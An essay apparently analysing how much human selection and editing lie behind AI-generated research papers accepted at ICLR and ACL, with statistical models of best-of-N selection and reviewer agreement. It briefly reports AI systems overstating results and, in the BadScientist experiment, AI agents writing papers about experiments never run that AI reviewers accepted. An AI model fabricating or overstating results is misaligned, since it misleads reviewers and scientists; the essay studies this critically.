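Figures can matter more than citations. A system can plot results with a few lines of code, but a diagram of a method is harder because someone has to decide what the reader needs to see. A good diagram can make a confusing method understandable, and reviewers tend to be kinder to papers they understand. When people draw the diagram, reviewers are partly judging a human explanation of the system's idea.

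Language editing has a similar but probably weaker effect, because current language models write fluent English and leave less to correct than models did a few years ago. Changes to a paper's claims matter more. Changing "our method is better" to "our method is about as good" takes only a few words, but it can prevent a rejection by a reviewer who has looked at the numbers. It can also hurt the paper's chances, because many reviewers want an improvement.

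### Counting the words

A later paper, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), describes a system that does research using coding agents, which are programs that write and run software by themselves. The researchers revised one of the system's manuscripts before submitting it to ALIFE, a conference on artificial life. They then measured their edits by comparing the two versions with a program that marks every insertion and deletion.

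They had inserted 1,329 words and deleted 630, or 32.8% and 15.6% of the original length. The original must have had about 4,050 words and the revised version about 4,750, so roughly 28% of the submitted text was new. The count comes from the paper's source files and treats a reworded sentence as a deletion plus an insertion, so it measures how much the text changed rather than how much the content changed.

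Some of the changes affected the content. The system had written that one learning algorithm "significantly exceeds" another, although the results were comparable. The researchers changed this to "performs on par with". They also added statistical analyses, removed several citations that didn't support the claims they were attached to, and added important references that the system had missed. One was the original work on the method under study, which survives only on an archived webpage. The researchers also checked that the code tested the hypotheses and that the tables and figures matched its output.

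The researchers call the generated manuscript an "intermediate research artifact", which is a modest and accurate description. Their paper is a submission and shouldn't be counted as another acceptance, but it shows that careful researchers may find much more than minor errors to correct in a generated paper. Carl's and Zochi's papers may have needed much less correction, but neither company's account includes a word count that would let readers compare.

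The *Paper Submissions* page of Agents4Science, a venue for AI-generated research, gives grades for the human and AI shares of the work at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing the experiments, analysing the data and writing. An A means that people did more than 95% of the work at that stage, and a D means that AI did. An overall score out of 12 adds up the AI's involvement across the stages.

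These grades are more informative than a label such as "fully AI-generated" because they show where people helped. If new words are a fair measure, the ALIFE manuscript would fall well short of a D for writing. But none of the four graded stages covers choosing between finished papers or writing a rebuttal, so a paper could earn the full 12 points even if people had picked it from fifty. Acceptance at the venue that uses these grades is also a different kind of evidence, because three AI reviewers score every paper.

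### What a closed system hides

Sakana published its code, its prompts and, eventually, its selection counts. Outsiders can run the system and see what a typical draft looks like, but they mostly have to trust the companies about Carl and the version of Zochi that wrote the ACL paper.

The most useful missing document is the unedited draft. With it, anyone could repeat the ALIFE researchers' comparison and see whether the edits were minor and whether "citation formatting" meant moving brackets or replacing sources.

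Outsiders also can't see the instructions people gave during the research. Intology writes that it supplied only a general area, but a single extra prompt, such as a suggestion to try a different comparison, might have changed the project, and only complete logs could rule out such a prompt. Outsiders would also need complete logs to check Carl's stop signals and the papers that either company discarded. Releasing the code for a finished experiment lets others test the result, but it doesn't show who proposed the experiment or how many other experiments failed.

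Both companies volunteered details that weaken their own headline claims, and Intology could easily have kept quiet about the rebuttal, so there is no particular reason to think either company lied. But companies have an incentive to call their contribution minor, and in these cases nobody outside can check whether it was.

The table compares the declared human work. "Not stated" means the accounts discussed here don't mention that work, so people may or may not have done it.

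| Paper and outcome | Human choices | Human changes to the manuscript | Human checks before submission | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2, ICLR 2025 workshop: scored above the threshold, then withdrawn | Venue, theme, idea, run and draft | None | Read the drafts and checked code | None |
| Carl's first paper, ICLR 2025 workshops | Continue and stop signals | Helped with related work; refined language; corrected citations and formatting | Reviewed code, reran experiments, checked novelty | Not stated |
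| Carl's other early papers, ICLR 2025 workshops: three of four accepted, counting the first paper | Continue and stop signals | Citations and formatting | Same as for the first paper | Not stated |
| Carl's full-length paper, ICLR 2025 workshop: accepted | Not stated | Minor edits to citations and formatting | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zochi's paper on adapting language models, ICLR 2025 workshop: accepted | Not stated | Diagram and final edits | Checked results and code | Not stated |
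| Zochi's ACL 2025 main-conference paper: accepted | Research area and the decision to submit this paper | Figures, citation formatting, minor formatting and writing fixes | Several internal reviews; verified all results and code | Written by people |
| *The Agentic Scientist*, ALIFE: submitted | Not stated | 1,329 words inserted and 630 deleted; claims, statistics and citations changed | Compared code with hypotheses, and tables and figures with code output | Not stated |

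## Is choosing among drafts a human contribution to the research?

Nobody at Sakana edited the paper that passed review, so the company's claim that AI produced it end to end depends largely on whether choosing among drafts is part of doing research. In TechCrunch's March 2025 article *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial argued that the team had used human judgement to pick the papers, so the result showed what people and AI can do together, not what AI can do alone.

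Sakana AI had written that people "merely" supplied a topic and picked three papers. The team has since defended this view with four arguments:

- Nobody altered the chosen paper.
- The system would have produced it without any filtering, only at greater cost.
- A professor does much the same when deciding which student's work is ready to submit.
- The aim was to find out whether at least one paper could pass, not how often that would happen.

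### What "unaltered" settles

If nobody altered Sakana's paper, the system wrote it, whereas people edited Carl's and Zochi's papers. But Sakana's team made choices between the stages of the process, and the claim that the system worked end to end covers those choices too. Yamada and colleagues word this claim carefully in their April 2025 report. They write that the system did everything "within any single run" and compare choosing ideas to deciding which experiments to fund.

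The comparison with funding works fairly well for ideas. An agency that backs one proposal out of 25 affects what scientists study, but nobody lists it as an author. The comparison works less well for runs and drafts, because people chose those after seeing how they turned out. If a drug company ran eight trials, read all the results and published one, few scientists would call that funding. They would ask about the other seven, since the choice affects what the published result means. Sakana's team gave better reasons for dropping runs than disappointing numbers, but someone still had to judge which code really tested the hypothesis.

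### Would the paper have existed anyway?

Yamada and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that without the filtering, the submissions "would still have been produced in their final form", along with many others. This is probably true of the accepted paper, because people only discarded things, so a system that had pursued every idea would have reached the same draft.

Giving each of the 25 ideas in that paper's pool eight runs and 24 drafts, as the chosen idea received, would not have been very expensive. The system would have completed 200 runs and written 600 drafts. The total would have been about $28,000 if each run cost $140, which is Jeff Clune's estimate per paper.

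The argument is weaker for the pest paper. According to one of the team's two accounts, people picked that idea and then downloaded a dataset for it, so the system would not have had the data without their choice.

The bigger problem is that nobody would know which of the 600 drafts would get through review, although at least one would. At an hour per draft, an expert would need about 15 working weeks to read them all.

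The argument that the paper would have existed without anyone selecting it would also defend a program that typed letters at random. That program would eventually produce a publishable paper, but this would not be impressive because it would need an enormous number of attempts. Sakana's team had only 24 drafts of the accepted paper to choose from, and some of the others might also have passed, which is far more impressive. Readers can see this difference only if they know how many drafts there were, so anyone who uses the argument needs to report that number too.

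The argument supports an existence claim, but not the claim that the system is reliable enough for people to use its papers without an expert sorting them first. Yamada and colleagues partly concede this in their supplement, writing that the filtering "speaks to the reliability of the current pipeline".

### A bad generator and a good reader

In a hypothetical case, a program writes 1,000 fluent drafts, only one of which is good. An expert reads them all and submits the good one, and reviewers accept it. Someone who knew nothing about the field would almost certainly have submitted a bad one. The two cases differ only in what the reader knows, so the acceptance depended on the expert's knowledge.

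How much a person contributes by choosing among drafts depends on how many of the program's drafts are good and how the bad ones fail. If half were good, a novice picking at random would succeed half the time, and an expert would add much less than if only one in 1,000 were good. If the 999 bad drafts all had question marks in place of citations, an assistant with a checklist could find the good one. If they failed because the code didn't test the hypothesis, the person choosing would have to understand the research nearly as well as someone who could have done it.

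Sakana's filters involved both kinds of work, from spotting broken citations to judging whether an experiment reflected its hypothesis. Yamada and colleagues call a more demanding form of this judgement "taste", the intuition experts use to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. They consider it a key skill of expert researchers and, after watching The AI Scientist work, they think the system lacks it. They also advise against taking its papers at face value and suggest that practitioners treat them as hints of promising ideas, which also depends on the reader's expertise.

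Sakana's own readers either missed problems in the accepted paper or chose it despite them. The paper reports that a method failed, but its code didn't apply the method as described and tested it mostly on questions from the training data. Readers choosing among drafts should use their judgment to decide whether such a failure is a finding or a bug. Their selection was still a human contribution to the research, though perhaps a smaller one than the amount of expert reading suggests.

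### Aiming for one acceptance

If the aim is to show that something is possible, it makes sense to try many times and present the best attempt. So choosing among drafts doesn't undermine the claim that The AI Scientist produced one paper good enough for a workshop.

However, Yamada and colleagues also call the submission a kind of Turing test for AI scientists, and perhaps the fairest test of the system's work. In Alan Turing's original proposal, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, sees whatever the machine replies, and tries to tell which is which. If an expert read 24 possible replies to every question and passed on the best one, the test would measure the machine and the expert together.

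As noted in the April 2025 report, the team could have avoided making the final choice by sending all 37 generated papers to peer review. It didn't want to, which spared the reviewers from having their work nearly doubled, since the workshop had 40 other submissions. People would still have chosen among the papers, but those people would have been the workshop's reviewers, and the rejections would have counted alongside any acceptance.

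### The professor and the students

The comparison with a professor is Sakana's best argument, because human papers go through selection too. Supervisors hold back weak manuscripts, laboratories abandon projects that don't work, and researchers throw away drafts before anyone else sees them. Conference acceptance rates don't account for this selection. In 2026, ICLR accepted 27.4% of the papers that people thought worth submitting, not of everything they tried. Comparing that figure with the acceptance rate of a system's unselected output holds the system to a stricter standard than people.

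Choosing among drafts isn't part of the system's work, although comparisons with human laboratories should take into account that they also select what they submit. A professor who helps decide what a laboratory submits is usually one of the authors, so the selector shares the credit. In its announcements, Sakana credits The AI Scientist with the acceptance, but the people who chose the paper aren't part of The AI Scientist.

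There are two consistent ways to assign credit for getting a paper through review. The first is to credit Sakana's researchers and their system together, which makes the comparison with a human laboratory reasonable. The second is to credit the system alone, which requires the system to choose among the drafts itself.

A good student does much of the selecting before the professor sees anything. A professor who had to read 24 versions of a paper to find one worth submitting would probably doubt that the student was ready to work alone, though the student might still be useful.

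According to Scientific American, Clune imagines a future in which AI systems make the discoveries and humans are reduced to curators. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told the magazine that she expects advanced interaction between people and AI, with people scrutinising the work and contributing to it. These roles may overlap, since choosing well requires scrutinising the work.

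### Could software have chosen?

If a program could have picked the same paper, the human selection was only a convenience, and Sakana could build the program into its system. FARS already automates some selection. As Tang and colleagues describe it, one agent accepts research proposals, rejects them or sends them back for revision. If proposals keep failing, the system goes ahead with the best available draft. After the main experiments, the system also checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis.

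Software can choose among drafts, but it might not choose well. Analemma submitted only a small subset of FARS's papers to a public research archive, and people first checked those papers for factual accuracy, valid citations and consistency with the underlying data.

Sakana's obvious candidate for automating the choice was its own Automated Reviewer. With its usual conference prompt, it rated all three workshop submissions below the acceptance bar. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, it rated one paper above the bar, the one the human reviewers also favoured. This is weak evidence that it can choose well, because a random pick from the three would have matched theirs a third of the time. Yamada and colleagues also don't say whether they recalibrated the prompt before or after seeing the human scores.

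People had already narrowed the 37 write-ups to three. Yamada and colleagues report no test in which the Automated Reviewer chose among all 37, so nobody knows whether it would have picked the accepted version from that paper's 24 drafts.

The reviewing program's results on human-written papers suggest that it would have struggled to pick out good drafts. The team tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. It accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. If one of 100 drafts were good, a program with these error rates would accept about 51 of the bad ones and probably the good one. It might do better on drafts with glaring faults, since many papers that ICLR rejects are decent.

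Human committees tend to err by rejecting good papers rather than accepting weak ones. In the NeurIPS experiment, each committee accepted only 17% of the papers the other had rejected, but rejected 52% of those the other had accepted. An expert who relied on one committee to find the single good draft would miss it about half the time.

The prompt also strongly affects which papers an automated reviewer accepts. In one set of tests, the Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 45% of rejected papers with the standard prompt. Telling it to accept when uncertain raised this to 88%. Telling it to reject when uncertain lowered it to 18%, but also made it turn down far more of the good papers. So even when selection is automated, the person who writes the prompt partly determines what is selected.

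A selector that keeps only one draft has to rank the drafts correctly, but it doesn't need a well-placed acceptance threshold. A standard measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Automated Reviewer reached 0.65 on the 2025 papers, only a little better than guessing.

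### Newer AI reviewers

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and researchers have since tested stronger models. The best result for AI reviewers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

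The AI reviewers in this study could also open supplementary files and source code. That would have been useful at the ICLR workshop, where the overlap between training and test data was visible in the code but not in the manuscript.

The study tested how well AI reviewers find faults in a paper, which is a different task from choosing the best of 24 drafts. The AI reviewers also lacked knowledge of particular subfields, lost track of material spread over several files and overstated minor problems. Asking several of them would help less than asking several people, because two AI reviewers raised the same issue more often than two humans did (21% against 3%). Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "complements to, not substitutes for" human ones.

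Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI review scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions less well than human scores did. They used a detector's labels to separate AI-generated reviews from the rest. On 8,015 papers that had received both kinds, average human scores predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for average AI scores. Both sets of reviews were used in the actual review process, so the AI scores may have influenced some of the decisions they were predicting.

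When the researchers had AI agents review ICLR papers, the agents gave much higher scores than human reviewers did. Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change which papers a selector preferred, but the AI scores also had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human ones (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Baumann and colleagues could raise the score an AI gave a paper by an average of 0.45 points just by having a language model rewrite the paper. Drafts that report the same experiments differ mostly in wording and presentation, so a program with this weakness could easily choose the draft with the most appealing style, as might a person in a hurry.

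*PaperOrchestra* (2026), which presents a system for writing research papers, reports more encouraging evidence. In 180 comparisons, eleven AI researchers judged versions of the same papers written by that system, other AI systems and the original human authors. Their preferences on overall quality correlated with those of a GPT-5 evaluator at about 0.65. This is closer to what Sakana's team did in its last filter, since the evaluator compared versions of one paper instead of scoring unrelated ones. The task was probably easier, though, because manuscripts from different systems are likely to differ more than two drafts from the same system. The human experts also liked dense, factual writing without obvious formatting cues, which the evaluator tended to mark down.

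None of this shows that a program can judge whether the experiments behind a draft are sound. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses BadScientist, an adversarial experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some gave a passing score even after raising integrity concerns. A program that selected drafts as these reviewers did could choose an invented result over a real one.

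Access to the research records helps an auditor detect methodological problems such as leaked test data. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, an auditor looking for such problems was right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records of how the system had done the work. Sakana's Automated Reviewer reads only the manuscript, although Yamada and colleagues suggest adding experiment logs in future.

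Software could probably take over Sakana's last filter first, because a simple program can detect most formatting faults. It's less clear that software could choose the ideas. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people favored proposals that human raters considered novel, while GPT-4o did not. Sakana's team looked for ideas that were feasible and suited the workshop, which may be easier for a model to judge than novelty. The middle filter, checking whether the code tests the hypothesis, is the hardest to automate and matters most to the science.

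These studies used older models than the best now available, so a current model might do well at all three. Sakana could test this fairly easily by asking one to choose from the 37 write-ups, with their code and logs, without telling it which drafts people had chosen, and then having human reviewers judge its pick.

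## How far can choosing the best draft raise the chance of acceptance?

If reviewers would accept 10% of a system's write-ups, a person who submits the one that seems best out of 24 has between a 10% and a 92% chance of acceptance, depending on how well they can predict the reviewers' scores. If they predict those scores about as well as reviewers usually agree with each other, the chance would be roughly 20% to 30%, so selection can double or triple it.

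These figures come from a simple model. Sakana's team did choose its accepted paper from a pool of 24, but the 10% is only an example, because reviewers never saw most of the system's write-ups.

### Submitting several papers

The simplest way to get a paper accepted is to submit a lot of them. If the base rate is p, a randomly chosen write-up fails with probability 1 − p. If k write-ups succeed or fail independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

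chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each submission has a 10% chance of acceptance, three submissions all fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which leaves a 27% chance of at least one acceptance. With 37 submissions, the number of write-ups Sakana's team had, the same system has a 98% chance.

People benefit from this too, because peer review involves a lot of luck. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, each of two committees rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. Someone who sends the same weak paper to ten conferences, with an independent 10% chance at each, has about a 65% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

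Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several private versions of a model there and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by luck alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

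Sakana's team submitted only three papers and had to choose them before seeing any reviews. Its choice could therefore raise the chance of acceptance only to the extent that the team could predict what reviewers would like.

### Submitting the best of 24

Suppose the average score reviewers would give each draft follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If reviewers would accept the top 10% of drafts, a draft needs a score above 1.28.

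The selector also rates every draft on the same kind of scale, and r is the correlation between these ratings and the reviewers' scores. At r = 0 the ratings are useless for predicting the scores, and at r = 1 they predict them perfectly.

The selector submits the draft with the highest rating. On average, the highest of two random draws from a normal curve is 0.56, the highest of ten is 1.54 and the highest of 24 is 1.95. But that is the selector's own rating of the winner, and reviewers will usually be less impressed. Their score has two parts:

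review score = r × selector's rating + √(1 − r²) × luck

Luck here means everything about the reviewers' verdict that the selector can't predict. It averages zero for the chosen draft, just as it does for any other draft, so the expected gain from choosing is r times the expected maximum. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove this rule in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, and Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) derive it independently for choosing among AI-generated videos in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*.

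At r = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 1.95 = 0.97, which puts the chosen draft's expected score 0.31 below the acceptance threshold of 1.28. The draft's score has a standard deviation of about 0.90, so the threshold is 0.34 standard deviations above the expected score. If the score is treated as normally distributed, the draft has about a 37% chance of acceptance.

The same calculation gives the chance of acceptance for other base rates and selectors, always with 24 drafts:

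| Base rate | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 24% | 37% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 52% | 69% | over 99% |

The last column equals 1 − (1 − p)²⁴, because a perfect selector succeeds whenever at least one of the 24 drafts is good enough. A selector with r = 0 does no better than picking at random.

Extra drafts help less and less. At r = 0.5 and a base rate of 10%, going from 24 drafts to 100 raises the chance of acceptance from 37% to 49%. Better judgement can make up for having fewer drafts. A perfect selector gains about as much from three drafts as a selector with r = 0.5 gains from 14.

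Sakana's three submissions came from pools of 24, seven and six write-ups, according to Yamada and colleagues. With a base acceptance rate of 10% and r = 0.5, the first would have a 37% chance of acceptance and the other two about 25% each. The chance of at least one acceptance would be about 64%, or about 49% at r = 0.3, compared with 27% for three write-ups picked at random. Sakana's result is therefore roughly what one would expect even if reviewers would reject the system's typical write-up.

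### How well can a selector predict the reviewers?

No selector can reach r = 1, because reviewers disagree. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees in 2014, the committees' average scores had a correlation of only 0.55, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). If each committee's score is the paper's true quality plus random error, even a selector who knew the true quality exactly would reach only r = √0.55, or about 0.74. In the example with 24 drafts and a 10% base rate, this lowers the highest possible chance of acceptance from 92% to about 58%.

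A single reader does much worse. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.18 between pairs of reviewers across all ICLR 2026 papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared one reviewer's rating with the average of the other two for 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions and found a similar correlation of 0.20.

If any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.18, one reader's rating should correlate at about 0.27 with the average of three reviewers' ratings. Three people read Sakana's drafts to select the submissions, and the average of three readers' ratings should correlate with the reviewers' average at about 0.40. In the example, the chance of acceptance is 22% with one reader and 30% with three.

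Current AI models may predict reviewers at least as well as a single person does. On 99 of the ICLR submissions, Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with two reviewers' average, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. The sample is too small to be sure the model was better.

All these correlations come from comparing different papers, and it's probably harder to rank drafts of the same paper. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a similar task in which GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between answers to the same one. GPT-5's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement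 over random picks that perfect choices would have achieved.

One reason was that GPT-5 often gave several answers the same score. In a separate test with pairs of answers, it achieved 21% of the possible improvement when it scored each answer separately and 61% when it compared the two directly. A person may likewise choose better by reading drafts side by side than by grading each one separately.

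Sakana's drafts may also have been easier to tell apart than ordinary submissions, because some had missing figures or broken citations. The team's r could therefore have been above 0.4 or below 0.2, and nobody has measured it.

### Where the model is too simple

The model treats the 24 drafts as independent, but drafts of one experiment share its flaws. Rewriting the text of Sakana's accepted paper, for example, couldn't have removed the overlap between its training and test data. Suppose half of the variation in review scores comes from the idea and the experiment, which all 24 drafts share. Choosing a draft then affects only the other half. At r = 0.5, the chance of acceptance falls from 37% to 27%, and even a perfect selector succeeds only a little more than half the time.

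Sakana's team also selected ideas and runs, which the model leaves out. Suppose that ideas, runs and drafts each account for a third of the variation and that the team judged all three with r = 0.5. Choosing one of 25 ideas, then one of eight runs, then one of 24 drafts would raise a 10% base rate to about 61%. This assumes that all 24 drafts came from the chosen run, which the published counts don't show. An r of 0.5 may also be too high for ideas, because it's difficult to predict how an idea will turn out before testing it.

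Another simplification is that the selector ranks the drafts, whereas Sakana's published filters mostly passed or failed them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a selector that accepts good candidates with one probability and bad ones with another, then submits a random candidate from those it accepted. A filter that agreed with reviewers about as well as one of the 2021 NeurIPS committees agreed with the other would accept 48% of the good drafts and 17% of the bad ones. From 100 drafts of which ten are good, it would keep about five good ones and 15 bad ones. A draft picked at random from those it kept would have a 24% chance of acceptance. Generating more drafts would hardly help, because the proportion of good ones among those kept would stay the same.

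A filter that checks only formatting may not improve the substance at all. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model got 21% of school mathematics problems right with one answer each. With 32 answers per problem, a perfect selector raised this to 77%, but a selector that checked only the format left it at 21%.

Sakana's last filter was probably more useful than that, since reviewers mark papers down for broken citations and missing figures. If half the drafts were visibly broken and reviewers would reject all of those, discarding them would double the acceptance rate from 10% to 20%. Producing more clean drafts wouldn't raise the rate further, because the filter couldn't rank them by the quality of their science.

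The normal curve is also an assumption. Reddy M and Karmakar found that outside their idealised model, correlation poorly predicted how much selection helped. One selector with r of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect selector would have, while some AI judges with r of about 0.12 achieved 74%. Those judges could recognise the best candidates even though their scores matched quality poorly overall.

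Selecting from a larger pool can even make the result worse. In a small programming test by the same researchers, the average quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell. The selector used only superficial features, and larger pools contained more bad programs that had them.

Something similar may happen with papers. In *CycleResearcher* (2024), an AI reviewer picked the best of 100 papers written by another AI system. Its average score for the papers rose from 5.36 without selection to 7.02 with it, well above the 5.69 it gave to papers that a conference had accepted. But human experts gave ten papers selected this way an average of 4.8, below the 5.5 average for ICLR submissions. The experts didn't score any of the system's unselected papers, so it's unclear how much selection helped, but the AI reviewer's scores greatly exaggerated how good the chosen papers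 were.

### What does one acceptance in three show?

The calculations so far start from a base rate. Readers of an announcement have to work backward from the result to the system that produced it, and three submissions are too few for much precision.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For Sakana's one acceptance in three tries, the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%. If the true rate were 0.8%, the chance of one or more acceptances would be 2.5%, and if it were 90.6%, the chance of one or none would also be 2.5%.

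The other companies' results are hardly more informative. Autoscience's three acceptances from four early submissions give an interval from 19% to 99%. Intology's single submission to ACL was accepted, which gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

These intervals describe papers that people had selected, and in some cases edited. The base rate behind them could be far lower. If Sakana's selected papers really had a one-in-three chance on average, the base rate would be:

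- 33% if the selection was no better than random
- about 19% if the team's r was 0.3
- about 12% if it was 0.5
- about 4% if the team could predict the reviewers perfectly

The workshop's reviewers saw only three of the 37 write-ups, so the acceptance rate for the full set is unknown. Dividing the one success by 37 to get a rate of 2.7% would be just as wrong, because it assumes that reviewers would have rejected all 34 they never saw. Those include 23 other drafts of the successful paper, some of which may have been nearly as good. Since reviewers accepted one of the three papers they read and rejected two, between one and 35 of the 37 would have passed, or 3% to 95%.

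The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because the team discarded many write-ups for visible faults, but only more reviews could show how near. The next best evidence comes from AI papers that nobody selected before review.

### Pass@k and missing drug trials

AI researchers use pass@1 for the chance that a system solves a task on a single try, and pass@k for the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), pass@k is appropriate when a person can choose the best of several outputs. A system that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 34% chance of succeeding all three times.

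An AI model can be much more likely to succeed at least once in many tries than on a single try. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking, and let them try each one 20 times. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52% of tries. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times.

These results also show that the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ can overestimate the chance of success when tries aren't independent. With a 52% chance on every try, it predicts that the model would almost certainly solve any task within 20 tries. But the model never solved 11% of the tasks, because some were much harder for it than others. Some research ideas may likewise never lead to an accepted paper, however many drafts a system writes about them.

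Sakana's stated aim, to find out whether at least one paper could pass, resembles pass@k. The base rate resembles pass@1. But evaluators normally calculate pass@k by checking every try. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate for N tries with C successes:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k failures) ÷ (ways to choose any k tries)

If reviewers had read all 37 write-ups and liked four, a random three would have included at least one they liked with probability 1 − 5,456/7,770, or about 30%. Without reviews of all 37, C is unknown.

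Medicine has a similar problem, called publication bias. If researchers mainly publish the trials in which a drug worked, doctors who read the journals will think it works better than it does. The full number of antidepressant trials is available because companies have to report them to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it approves a drug.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* compares 105 such trials with the published literature. The FDA judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. The missing trials alone raised the share of positive trials from 50% to 68%.

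The selection also makes the drugs look more effective. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, measured the benefit over placebo in standard deviations. For four newer antidepressants, the benefit was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, a gap of 0.05. The gap for older drugs was 0.10.

The comparison with AI papers is imperfect because one acceptance is enough to show that a system can write an acceptable paper, whereas one positive trial doesn't show that a drug works. But estimating how often either succeeds still requires counting the failures.

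### Selection and editing raise the chance in different ways

Choosing among the antidepressant trials raised the share that looked positive from 50% to 68%, and changes in how the authors presented them raised it to 81%. Ten of the 25 published negative trials looked positive in the journals because the authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or changed which outcome counted as the main one.

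AI papers can benefit from both selection and editing. Selection can't produce a paper better than the best draft in the pool, but editing changes the draft itself, so it can help even if the system wrote only one.

Suppose an edit raises a draft's review score in the model by half a standard deviation. With a base rate of 10%, editing one random draft gives it a 22% chance of acceptance. Choosing the best of 24 drafts with r = 0.5 and not editing it gives 37%. Doing both gives about 58%. The size of the editing effect is made up, but the example shows why we can't tell from an acceptance alone how much selection or editing contributed.

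An edit can also replace a lot of selection. Someone might have to generate 10 or 20 drafts to find one without broken citations, but could fix the first draft in a few minutes. The two accepted papers might look identical, but only the unedited one would be evidence that the system can produce clean citations by itself.

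## How do reviewers rate AI papers that nobody hand-picked?

Reviewers mostly rate these papers well below the bar for acceptance. The most extensive evidence comes from Analemma's system FARS, which wrote 166 papers in early 2026. Volunteers reviewed 140 of them and gave an average score of about 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the acceptance threshold. Of the 95 papers that more than one person reviewed, only two averaged 6. Other studies from 2026 also found few or no papers that human readers would accept, but AI models have improved a lot since those tests.

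### 166 papers in 417 hours

Analemma ran FARS for 417 hours, or about 17 days, starting on 12 February 2026. The system had 160 graphics processors and finished a paper every two and a half hours on average. According to Tang and colleagues, the run cost about $186,000, or roughly $1,120 per paper. The per-paper cost is eight times Jeff Clune's estimate for The AI Scientist.

The company streamed the run publicly and posted every finished paper online with its code, logs and results. Tang and colleagues wanted to show everything the system produces, including weak papers and failed ideas.

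Analemma supplied nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents and ways to train small language models. FARS could work on other topics and did so in 94 of the 166 papers. The largest topic it added was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers.

FARS writes short papers by design. Each one states a hypothesis and tests it, and the system can still write a paper if the hypothesis is wrong. As with Sakana's workshop, the system doesn't have to beat an existing method to have something to report.

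### How the volunteers rated them

Analemma advertised for reviewers on social media and received 583 applications. It chose 88 people, mostly PhD students, and 72 of them had already reviewed more than 20 papers. Only 55 people sent in reviews. They chose which papers to review, with at most three reviewers per paper, and nobody reviewed 26 of the papers. Tang and colleagues discarded two invalid reviews, which left 282.

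Analemma required the reviewers to check each manuscript against the paper's code, logs and raw data. They looked for eight kinds of problem, including invented citations and results that the logs didn't support. Sakana's workshop reviewers had only the manuscript.

| Overall rating | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| 0 (strong reject) | 8.2% |
| 2 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 31.2% |
| 6 (acceptance threshold) | 17.7% |
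| 8 or 10 | None |

The mean rating across all reviews was 3.17, and the highest rating any reviewer gave was 6. Sixteen papers, or 11.4% of those reviewed, averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer.

A paper with one reviewer is more likely to receive only 6s than a paper with two or three. If every review had a 17.7% chance of being a 6, regardless of the paper, two reviewers would both give a 6 only about 3% of the time. But this doesn't fully explain why papers with one reviewer did better. They received a 6 in 14 of 45 reviews (31%), compared with 36 of 237 (15%) for the other papers. Luck alone probably doesn't explain that gap. Perhaps some volunteers chose papers on niche topics they especially liked.

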